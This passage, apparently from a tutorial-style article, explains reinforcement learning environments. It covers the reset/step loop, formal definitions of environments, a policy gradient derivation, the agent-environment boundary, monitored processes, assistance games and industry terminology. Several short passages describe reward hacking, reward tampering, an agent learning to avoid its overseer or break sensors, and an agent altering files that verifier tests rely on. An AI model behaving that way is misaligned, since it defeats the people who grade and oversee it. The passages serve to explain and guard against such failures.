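# What an environment is in reinforcement learning: human reviewers, board games, SAT checkers and simulators as sources of reward

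## What is an environment in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, play video games or control robots, and it is now a regular stage in training chatbots. The program being trained makes a choice, receives a number called the *reward* that scores how things went, and adjusts itself so that choices with high rewards become more likely. The *environment* is whatever takes in the program's choices and returns the reward, along with any other information.

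Many environments in reinforcement learning resemble places, such as a maze, a racetrack, or a simulated office full of files and messages. But the term also covers a person who reads and grades answers, a game of Go, and a short program that tests whether some true-or-false values satisfy a logic formula. The same learning rule can train on all of them.

### The loop

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field, calls the learner the *agent* and everything outside it the environment. The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation*, which is information about the current situation, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent then acts again. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A policy usually assigns probabilities to actions, so the same agent may act differently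 when it meets the same situation twice. Training changes the policy. An *episode* is one run from a starting point to an end, such as one game or one answered question.

In Go, the first observation is an empty board. The agent places a stone, the opponent replies, and the agent sees the new position and receives a reward of 0. This repeats until the game ends, when the reward is, for example, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A *transition* is the change an action makes to the state of the environment. Here it includes the opponent's reply, because the opponent is part of the agent's environment. The *grader* is the part that turns the finished game into +1 or −1. A grader may be a program, a neural network or a person.

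Programmers have a standard way of writing this loop down. It comes from a library of practice tasks that Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, presented as a common interface for the field. Every environment in the library answers to two calls, `reset` and `step`:

```python
observation = env.reset()            # begin an episode
done = False
total_reward = 0

while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)  # the policy chooses
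    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
    total_reward += reward
```

`reset` puts the environment into a starting state, often a random one, and returns the first observation. `step` carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and `info`, which holds extra data for the programmer. Brockman and colleagues deliberately specified the form of the environment but not of the agent. Some agents learn a little after every step, others collect many episodes and learn from the batch, and both can use the same two calls. The run-loop in *dm_control* (2020), a DeepMind library of simulated control tasks, also uses them.

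The interface doesn't specify how `step` works. It may run a physics engine for a hundredth of a second of simulated time, or it may show the action to a person, wait for them to type a number, and return that number. OpenAI launched Gym with environments for adding long numbers, playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots, and playing Go against a fixed opponent, a program named Pachi. An agent written for one of these needs a different input and output format for another, but the same theory applies to both.

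Small details of `step` can still change what an agent learns. The original Gym had one flag for the end of an episode. Its maintained successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), separates two reasons for stopping. *Termination* depends on the state, as when someone has won or the robot has fallen over. *Truncation* means that time ran out while the task could have gone on. The paper gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, no reward follows it, so an agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash. If the finish is a truncation, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

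### The general definition

The loop does not specify what `step` has to be in general. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted to score any machine on any task, so their definition uses only probability and does not assume that a task has a board, a body or a screen.

In their set-up the environment and the agent take turns sending symbols, and the environment begins. Each of its signals is a *perception* with two parts, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. A toy set of perceptions might contain (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The exchange builds up a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$, where $a$ stands for an action. The environment is then a function $\mu$ that assigns a probability to each possible next perception:

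$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \ldots o_{k-1} r_{k-1} a_{k-1})$$

An environment is defined as a probability for each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's latest action. The agent is defined similarly, as a probability for each possible next action given the history so far.

Two things follow. The material of the environment has dropped out of the description, so that if a person and a program give the same probabilities after every possible history, they are the same environment. And the task is part of the environment, since the reward arrives inside the perception. To set an agent a different task one writes a different $\mu$. (Legg and Hutter themselves had doubts about whether the reward belongs there, a question with a literature of its own.)

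Legg and Hutter place only light conditions on $\mu$. The sets of actions and perceptions must be finite, and each reward must be between 0 and 1. Their measure of intelligence also requires that the total reward not exceed 1 and that a program be able to compute the probabilities. This last condition allows chance, because a program can easily compute the probabilities of coin tosses even though it cannot compute a typical run of them in advance. The condition is not known to exclude human reviewers either. They are physical systems, and Legg and Hutter observe that nobody has shown that any physical system violates it.

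Arbital's *Problem*, an entry from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's AI control blog, uses a broad definition in which a learner interacts with an unknown environment over an episode and eventually receives a real-valued reward. Christiano points out that this includes methods that few people would call reinforcement learning, such as blind search over policies.

Legg and Hutter's own worked example is about as small as an environment can be. The agent can play 0 or 1, it observes nothing, and its reward equals its last action:

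$$\mu(r_k \mid o_1 \ldots a_{k-1}) = 1 - |r_k - a_{k-1}|$$

If the agent has just played 1, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1. An agent that always plays 1 is clearly the best, but other agents are harder to compare. For example, one agent might toss a fair coin every turn to choose between 0 and 1, while another plays 0 for the first 100 turns, plays 1 until turn 5,000, and tosses a coin from then on. The coin-tosser does better at first and worse for a long middle stretch, and after that the two earn rewards at the same rate. Which agent is better depends on how one weighs early rewards against late ones.

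The quantity that training tries to raise therefore needs a definition too. It is the *return*, in the simplest case the sum of all rewards in an episode. For tasks without a natural end the usual choice is a discounted sum,

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice matters in practice. Sutton and Barto set their readers the puzzle of a maze-running robot that gets +1 for escaping, 0 at all other times, and shows no improvement. With a plain sum, an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both earn exactly 1, so the robot has no reason to hurry. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze mends this.

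### The Markov decision process as a special case

Conditioning on the whole history keeps the definition general but makes it clumsy, since the number of possible histories multiplies with every turn. Most textbooks start from a tidier object, the *Markov decision process*. Suppose the environment has a state $s$, the observation shows the agent that entire state, and the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the latest action. The history before that adds nothing, and the long formula shrinks to

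$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Sutton and Barto build their book on this function. The condition that makes it possible is the *Markov property*, and they treat it as a demand on the state: it must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A single photograph of a flying ball fails the test because it does not show which way the ball is going. A photograph plus a velocity passes.

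Sutton and Barto describe the whole environment of their can-collecting robot in a table of ten rows. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for empty cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability $\beta$. With probability $1 - \beta$ the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

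Often the agent cannot see the full state, just as a card player cannot see the other players' hands. In *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan (2023) describes the fully visible case, where the observation and the state are the same, as the exception. The other cases are called partially observable Markov decision processes. In these, the hidden state still has the Markov property but the observations do not, so an agent may do better if it keeps its own summary of the history. Gym's two calls correspond roughly to this version. According to Towers and colleagues, `reset` draws a starting state and returns an observation of it, while `step` draws the next state and returns an observation of it together with the reward. Legg and Hutter's definition also covers this case, because a hidden state and a rule for what the agent sees of it together determine the probability of each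 next perception given the history.

Given the robot's ten-row table, one can compute the best policy without ever running the robot. Ahilan describes the methods for this, known as dynamic programming, which require a perfect model of the environment. The table for Go would be far too large to write out, and nobody knows the entries for a human reviewer. Training in these cases has to rely on samples, and one can show algebraically that this is possible.

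### Why the learner needs only the rewards

The most direct way to learn from samples is the *policy gradient*. The standard derivation, in Part 3 of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, assumes a Markov decision process, but the same steps work with Legg and Hutter's histories in place of states.

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it; in a neural network these are the weights. Let $h_k$ stand for the history up to and including the $k$-th perception, so that $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a_k$ at that point. Call a complete episode $\tau$ and its return $R(\tau)$. The aim is a high average return over all the episodes that might occur:

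$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

An episode comes about by turns. The environment opens with a perception, the policy picks an action, the environment responds, and so on. The probability of an episode with $n$ actions is therefore a product in which the two kinds of term alternate:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \mu(o_1 r_1) \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\; \mu(o_{k+1} r_{k+1} \mid h_k a_k)$$

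To improve the policy one needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the list of slopes that shows how $J$ responds to a small change in each parameter. The return of a given episode is just the sum of the numbers recorded in it, so it does not vary with $\theta$, and only the probability needs differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

In this form the sum is useless, because it runs over every possible episode. A rule from school calculus helps. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, which gives $\nabla_\theta P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$. Put that in, and the sum turns back into an average over episodes that the agent actually produces:

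$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau \left( R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) \right)$$

The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log \mu(o_1 r_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) + \log \mu(o_{k+1} r_{k+1} \mid h_k a_k) \right)$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$. The parameters sit inside the policy. No $\mu$ term contains them, so the derivative of every $\mu$ term is zero, and what remains is

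$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau \left( R(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) \right)$$

The environment has vanished from the expression inside the average. It still decides which episodes occur and what rewards they carry, but the learner does not need a formula for it. It runs $N$ episodes, adds up the rewards in each, and takes the mean:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k^{(i)} \mid h_k^{(i)})$$

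Then it moves the parameters a small distance in the direction of $\hat{g}$ and repeats the process with the new policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update makes the actions in rewarded episodes more probable and does not directly make the actions in other episodes less probable.

Legg and Hutter's two-action environment, cut down to one action per episode, gives a simple check of the estimate. The policy plays 1 with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and 0 otherwise. When the agent plays 1, the reward is 1 and the estimate is the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$, which is $1 - p$. Playing 0 earns no reward, so the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore $p(1-p)$, which equals the slope of the expected reward, $p$. At $p = 0.5$ this slope is 0.25, so the agent shifts towards playing 1.

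The reward of 1 could instead come from a program that tests whether the agent's value satisfies the one-variable formula "$x$", which is true when $x$ is 1, or from a clerk who reads each answer and approves it if it is 1. The sampled numbers and every update would be the same.

The result holds only if $\mu$ does not contain $\theta$. The environment can react to the agent's actions in any way, because those reactions are already part of the history. But if a grader scored the network's weights directly, differentiation would leave an extra term and the formula would be wrong. The episodes must also come from the current policy. OpenAI warns that the quantity a programmer minimises to compute $\hat{g}$ does not measure performance and can keep falling while the policy gets worse.

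The derivation also does not guarantee that learning will be quick. The estimate is right on average, but any single batch of episodes may be far off. If every sampled episode earns 0, then $\hat{g}$ is 0 and $\theta$ does not change. OpenAI describes two standard ways to reduce the noise. The first is to credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, since it cannot have caused the earlier ones. The second is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the return the agent would expect from that point anyway. This leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. By the same argument, a reviewer who gave every answer seven out of ten would, on average, teach the agent nothing, because the agent learns only from differences between rewards.

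Developers of language models routinely use this split between the learning rule and the source of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a procedure in which a developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a *reward model* to predict them, and finally optimises the language model against those predictions with a reinforcement learning algorithm of their choice. Lambert also lists a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for subjects in which answers can pass or fail a check. The two stages take their rewards from different sources but can use the same algorithm.

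### Four environments side by side

The definition fits a formula checker and a human reviewer equally well, but the two fill its slots with very different things.

| Environment | What the agent observes | What an action is | Who computes the reward | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT checker | A logic formula | A true-or-false value for every variable | A program that evaluates the formula | Once, after the values are in |
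| Board game | The position on the board | A legal move | A program that applies the rules | At the end of the game |
| Simulator | Readings from a simulated world, such as joint angles or a screen image | A control signal, a click or a command | Code written by the task's designers | Often at every step, sometimes only at the end |
| Human reviewer | A question or request | A complete answer | A person, or a reward model trained on people's judgements | After the answer is finished |

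These entries are typical, but a designer could choose others. A SAT checker (SAT is short for satisfiability, the question of whether any set of values makes a formula true) could accept the value of one variable at a time. An agent that writes text can treat the whole answer as a single action, or treat each fragment of a word as a separate action, with a reward of 0 until the last. Sutton and Barto allow for this because they let a time step be any stage of a decision, not just a fixed interval. OpenAI said it built Gym partly because small differences in the reward or the set of actions can drastically change how hard a task is. Brockman and colleagues raise an environment's version number whenever it changes, because results from before and after the change are not comparable.

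The reward deserves the closest attention, because the policy gradient increases whatever number is used as the reward. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. They warn that a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. This would be *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The learning rule treats such episodes the same as the intended ones, because the reward is its only measure of success.

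## Where is the line between agent and environment, and on which side is the reward?

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually treat most of a robot as part of the environment, although the agent-environment loop suggests that the whole machine is the agent and the environment is the room around it. Where they draw the line determines what counts as an action and what a mathematical guarantee covers. It also bears on an old objection to the loop, that rewards seem to belong to whoever is pursuing them and not to the outside world.

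### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors. The agent can send a voltage to a motor, but how the arm moves also depends on the load, the friction and the state of the gears. An animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are part of the environment for the same reason.

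The line between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Likewise, the board is still a Go program's environment even when the program has all the rules written into it.

Sutton and Barto apply the rule to rewards as well. A robot may carry the code that computes its reward, and an animal presumably computes its rewards in its own body, but Sutton and Barto count the computation as external to the agent because it defines the task. An agent that could set its reward at will could give itself the maximum whatever it did, and would have nothing to learn. The agent can still affect the reward through its actions. Sometimes an action can even interfere with the machinery that computes the reward, which is called reward tampering and is a central worry in the comparison of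 human and formal graders.

The rule leaves a lot of freedom. In one of the textbook's exercises, the reader considers where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel or, further out, the torques on the tyres. Further in, they could be muscle twitches, which would make the driver's legs part of the environment. They could also be much higher-level choices about where to drive. The reader has to say whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. In the main text, Sutton and Barto say that in practice the line is settled once someone has picked the states, actions and rewards, and with them a particular decision problem.

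In their example of a can-collecting robot, the line between agent and environment runs inside the robot. The agent makes only the high-level choices, so the software that steers the robot and moves its gripper is part of the environment. A complicated robot can also contain several agents, each with its own boundary. A high-level agent's decisions are then part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

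Theory gives little help in choosing where to draw the line. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process and its relatives, but no standard model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, because it is only one example of what an agent might run. They argue that without a standard model of an agent, researchers struggle to study the boundary in any general way.

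### An environment inside the body

Barto, who co-wrote the textbook, later redrew its diagram in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). He defines the agent as the component inside an animal or robot that learns from rewards, and warns against treating the whole animal or robot as the agent. Everything else is environment, which he divides in two. The *external environment* is the world outside the organism. The *internal environment* is everything inside the organism except the learning component, and it includes the *critic*, which turns the current situation into a reward signal.

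On this picture, every reward signal comes from inside the organism. A pat on the head is an event in the external environment, and the critic responds by producing a signal. Drinking water produces a signal that depends on both the drink and the animal's thirst, and recalling a memory may produce one without any outside event. The agent's actions can also be internal, such as releasing a hormone. Barto borrows from neuroscience the distinction between a reward, which is an object or event that brings an animal back for more, and a reward signal, which is what the reward neurons in its brain produce. The number $r$ in the equations corresponds to the reward signal.

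This helps with an objection people still raise, that reward should not be modelled as part of the environment. According to the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, the researchers Yoav Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii both make this objection. Goldberg thinks reward belongs to the agent. He has a point, because although food and water are part of the world, whether they are rewarding seems to depend on who is eating and drinking.

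Barto retells a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats that were hungry during training ran faster than rats that were not. Another group trained hungry, then ran the same alley for the same food when they were no longer hungry. Only the rats had changed, but they slowed down at once, before they had any chance to find out that the food was now less rewarding.

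Barto answers by splitting the state into an internal and an external component, $s = (s^{\text{int}}, s^{\text{ext}})$. Hunger is part of the internal component, food is part of the external one, and the reward signal may depend on both. The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ needs no other change. I think most of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Goldberg is right that the reward is on the agent's side if the agent is the organism, and Sutton and Barto are right that it is outside if the agent is the learning component.

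Curiosity is a harder case. A strange object sits in the external environment, but how strange it is depends on what the animal has already seen. Barto concludes that the line between internal and external environment does not match the psychologists' line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a prize. He puts memories and beliefs in the internal environment. The policy gradient can accommodate a novelty score computed from a log of past observations, provided one counts everything in the log as part of the history, but not a score computed from the policy's own parameters $\theta$. (The same blog post argues that rewards for surprise or prediction error, as researchers usually formulate them, cannot explain human curiosity anyway.)

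Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that an artificial agent's reward most often comes from a function explicitly programmed by a person, who is a third party alongside the agent and the environment. The agent's updates will be identical whether that person stores the function in the agent's file or the simulator's.

### One problem, two guarantees

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of where to draw the line between agent and environment does not affect many learning algorithms, but greatly affects what theorists prove about them.

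His first example comes from Atari games. Programmers commonly shrink the games' high-resolution screen images before the neural network receives them. We can treat the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first, and the program runs the same way in both cases. But many algorithms estimate $Q^*$, the best return achievable after taking a given action in a given state. The two descriptions have different states, so they generally have different functions $Q^*$.

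Jiang then gives an example that can be worked out by hand. In each one-step episode, the agent sees a *context*, takes the only available action, and receives a reward. The algorithm has a set of candidate functions that predict the reward, picks the one with the smallest average squared error on past data, and acts on that function's predictions. In this example, the set contains only one function, which always predicts 0.5.

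A standard kind of guarantee for this algorithm is

$$v \;\ge\; v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v$ is the average reward of the learned policy and $v^*$ is the best possible average. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the average squared gap between the true expected reward and the closest candidate function.

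In the first description there are two contexts, A and B, which are equally likely. The action pays 1 in A and 0 in B. The best possible average is 0.5. The candidate function is off by 0.5 in both contexts, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0.25$, and the guarantee is

$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$$

In the second description there is one context, and the action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The candidate function exactly matches the true expected reward of 0.5, so $\epsilon_{\text{approx}} = 0$ and the guarantee is 0.5.

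The algorithm cannot tell these two cases apart. In both, it receives a run of ones and zeros, predicts 0.5 every time, and records a squared error of 0.25. The only difference is whether the step that erases the distinction between A and B counts as part of the agent or the environment. The first guarantee is worthless because no reward in the problem is below 0. The policy earns 0.5 on average with or without a guarantee, because it has no other action to take. Jiang chose the example to show the inconsistency on its own, without any loss of reward.

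Jiang fixes the problem by weakening the theorem's assumption. The usual assumption is that some candidate function equals the true expected reward in every state. Jiang requires only that some candidate match the average reward over the kinds of data that the candidates' own policies would produce, and that minimising squared error reliably pick it out. The function that always predicts 0.5 meets both conditions in either description, so the new guarantee is 0.5 in both. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that an analysis does not depend on the boundary if it refers to states and actions only through the outputs of the candidate functions, averaged over naturally collected data.

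The best possible reward also depends on where the line is drawn. Suppose the example had a second action that gave a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that could see the context would get 1 every time, while one that could not would average 0.5. An average of 0.5 is therefore optimal for the second agent but only half of what the first could get. So a paper's claim that an agent is near-optimal depends on what the agent is assumed to see.

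Jiang notes in passing that the boundary is subjective only once the form of the learned function is fixed. If training also adjusts the step that shrinks the screen image, the numbers inside that step are part of $\theta$, so the step must be part of the agent. A workable rule for the systems in use today is that whatever training changes is part of the agent, and any other component can go on either side.

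### Taking the reward out of the environment

Legg and Hutter's definition, like the Gym interface, delivers the reward along with the observation. Several research programmes separate them, for different reasons.

The mildest separation between reward and environment is a convention for classifying research. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 2,000 papers to classify environments, and its scheme has to show when two papers use the same world for different purposes. It defines the environment as the states, the actions and the transitions between states. The reward function belongs to a separate *task*, along with the starting states, the discount factor and the stopping condition. One maze can then host several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps, and "grasp the cup" can stay the same task while the friction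 changes. The paper acknowledges that the standard literature often uses "environment" to cover both the environment and the task.

This division suits mazes and robots, where a complex world exists before anyone sets a goal in it. It suits a SAT checker less well, because without the reward only a formula, a list of possible answers, and a transition to the end of the episode remain. Nearly everything of interest is in the "task", as it is when a person grades single answers.

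Other proposals change which rewards the agent sees. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it sees every reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider a household robot whose owner reacts when the robot cleans the dishes or spills water. If the owner is out, the robot gets no reaction, but spilling water is still bad.

They model this with two connected processes. The environment always generates a reward $r^{\text{e}}$, which the agent does not see directly. A second process, the *monitor*, has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It shows the agent a substitute,

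$$\hat r^{\text{e}} \sim \mathcal{M}(r^{\text{e}}, s^{\text{m}}, a^{\text{m}})$$

which may be accurate, distorted, or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that there is nothing to see. Monitoring can have a reward or cost of its own, $r^{\text{m}}$, for instance if asking uses up resources. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^{\text{e}} + r^{\text{m}}$, even though it only observes $\hat r^{\text{e}}$ and $r^{\text{m}}$.

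The symbol $\bot$ matters because it is different from zero. If a programmer recorded every blank as 0, the result would be an ordinary environment in which spilling water is penalized only when the owner is home. A standard algorithm trained there would not learn to be careful in an empty house, and might learn to avoid the owner. Parisi and colleagues want to prevent both outcomes, and to keep the agent from learning to break sensors to avoid bad feedback. One could instead treat the owner's anger at finding a wet floor as a delayed reward, but they reply that the reward would then depend on events long past, or the state would have to include a record of them.

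*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the principle with a human supervisor. If the supervisor leaves, the agent stops observing rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The paper also considers actions whose rewards the agent can never observe. In one example, the outcome of moving left will always be unknown. A pessimistic agent assumes that a snake is there and stays away, which is the best policy if we judge policies by their worst case. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies how such agents might generalise to new situations.

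*Assistance games* place the reward further from the agent, in a person's preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) introduced them under the name in its title, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) treats the two names as equivalent. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{\text{H}}, a^{\text{R}}; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the human wants, not the parameters of a policy. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and learns more by watching the human.

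In their example, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples earns a reward of $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\theta = 0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips, and that the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely.

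A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as ordinary efficient behaviour would learn only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, which are really worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, for a reward of 1, and the robot takes this to mean that the human likes them about equally, the robot makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. The human gives up 0.04, and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not always the best way to teach it.

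This result depends on treating the human as an actor. Earlier work had modelled the person being helped as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give that person a policy of their own, which lets them describe the person's reason to teach the robot. But they also prove that any such game can be turned back into a problem with a single actor, an imaginary coordinator who instructs both the human and the robot. The human's preferences then become a hidden part of the state, so with 10 states of the world and 5 possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator faces 50 hidden states. The line between agent and environment can therefore also be drawn around the human and the robot together.

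The framework makes strong assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes, as is usual, that both players know the initial distribution over the human's goals, but people rarely know what distribution a machine starts with. Fickinger and colleagues warn that when several people want different things, results from voting theory apply and people may have an incentive to mislead the robot about their preferences.

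In the basic loop, the signal an agent receives is the reward, whereas monitored processes and assistance games treat the signal as evidence about the reward. A designer who uses either of the latter must still train the agent, and a policy gradient needs a number for every episode. If the designer fills in a missing number with an estimate of what the owner would have said, training will increase that estimate. It is therefore safest to use "reward" for the number that enters the update, and to describe what a person wanted separately, since the number may not track it.

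### What practitioners call an environment

Companies that train language models now buy and build environments in large numbers, and their terms now differ from the textbook's. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2026, gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. They define an environment as the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated application. A task, in their account, is a prompt plus a grader. A copy of a spreadsheet program might be one environment with hundreds of tasks, each requiring a different table or chart.

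Barber and Denain add that the terms are not fully standardised. They describe a traditional usage in which the environment includes the reward function and the distribution of starting states, and a task is one starting state. Some people in the industry use "environment" for a single software container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. Most mathematics problems need no environment in the industry's sense, because the model uses no tools, but a mathematics problem with an answer checker is a complete environment by the textbook's definition. Training on human feedback is also reinforcement learning, but they report that people tend to think of it as a separate category, and that different people often work on it.

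NVIDIA's *Environments*, a page of documentation for its NeMo Gym software, includes everything except the model in the environment: a dataset of tasks, a verifier that computes the reward, the state that changes during an attempt, and the *agent harness*. The harness is the program that calls a language model repeatedly, runs the model's tool calls, and decides when the task is done. The same page defines an agent as a model plus a harness, so the harness belongs to both the agent and the environment. This overlap makes sense when training changes only the model's weights, because the harness is then a fixed component and can go on either side of the line.

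NVIDIA uses "runtime" for the infrastructure that executes an environment, and "sandbox" for an isolated runtime, for example one with a fresh container for each episode, so that code the agent writes cannot do damage elsewhere. The sandbox doesn't define the task, but it can affect what the agent can reach. In one of the two formats that NeMo Gym accepts, the verifier's tests can run either in the sandbox where the agent has been working or in a new one. If they run in the agent's sandbox, the agent may have altered files the tests rely on.

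Software libraries show the same variety. Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, compared the code of 18 of them and found that people use "environment", "simulator" and "framework" loosely. For example, the driving simulator CARLA is often called an environment. In the common structure they extracted, the simulator is one part of the environment. Another part, the environment core, passes actions to the simulator, collects observations and computes rewards. The reward is therefore computed inside the environment but outside the simulator.

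| Source | What the environment contains | Where the reward is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | Everything the agent cannot change arbitrarily | In the environment |
| Luo and colleagues | States, actions and transitions | In the task |
| Barber and Denain | Available actions and the surroundings that determine their effects | In the grader, as part of the task |
| NVIDIA | Dataset, agent harness, verifier and state | In the verifier, inside the environment |
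| Liu and David | Simulator, adapter and environment core | In the environment core |

These usages conflict only in terminology, since each describes a system that takes in actions and produces observations and a reward. But the terminology can mislead readers who compare claims, because "we trained on a thousand environments" could mean a thousand simulated applications or a thousand bug reports.

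### Is the definition too broad?

This definition is so broad that a critic might say it excludes nothing. It even covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the correct answers attached, and which textbooks normally contrast with reinforcement learning. In sorting photographs, for example, the observation is a photograph $x$, the action is a label, and the reward is 1 if the label matches the correct one, $y$, and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts one step.

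It is true that almost any learning problem fits, but putting a problem into this form can throw information away. Barto notes that machine learning reserves the word "teacher" for a source that tells the learner what it should have done, while a critic only scores what it did. The cost of swapping one for the other is easy to calculate. For a single photograph, the policy gradient averages over the labels that the policy might choose, and only the correct one has a reward:

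$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Supervised learning with the usual loss function moves the parameters along $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The average policy gradient step has the same direction, but is multiplied by the probability that the policy already gives to the right answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, the average step is a thousand times smaller, and 999 guesses in a thousand produce no update. So anyone who has the correct labels should train on them directly, even if the problem can be written as an environment.

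The definition also requires the reward to be a single number, which restricts the goals it can express. Abel and colleagues report a result by Bowling and others that a standard reward function can capture someone's preferences over outcomes exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires every pair of outcomes to be either ranked or tied. If someone holds that justice and happiness cannot be measured on a common scale, no such reward function can represent their preferences.

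The stronger reply is that the definition is useful because it is broad. Barto regards the abstraction as a distinct advantage, because it let the theory develop without assumptions about how particular rewards come about. But it also means that we learn very little about a system from hearing that it was "trained with reinforcement learning" until someone describes the environment. Suppose two copies of the same network are trained with the same algorithm, one with a formula checker and the other with human graders, and they develop different habits. The update rule can't explain the difference, so we have to look at what each copy observed and which actions its environment rewarded.

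## What does a SAT checker or other formal checker provide?

A SAT checker is a very simple environment. The agent reads a logic formula, submits a true-or-false value for each variable, and receives a 1 if the values satisfy the formula or a 0 if they don't. Developers of language models now train on many similar checkers. Some compare a final answer with a stored one, some run tests on code, and some check a mathematical proof line by line. These checkers are appealing because an exact rule, rather than opinion, determines the reward. But the agent can learn from the rule only if it sometimes satisfies it, and the result is useful only if satisfying the rule amounts to doing what the designers wanted.

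### Checking a formula

SAT problems usually come as a list of *clauses* joined by "and". Each clause is a list of variables, some of them negated, joined by "or". With $\lor$ for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", a small example is

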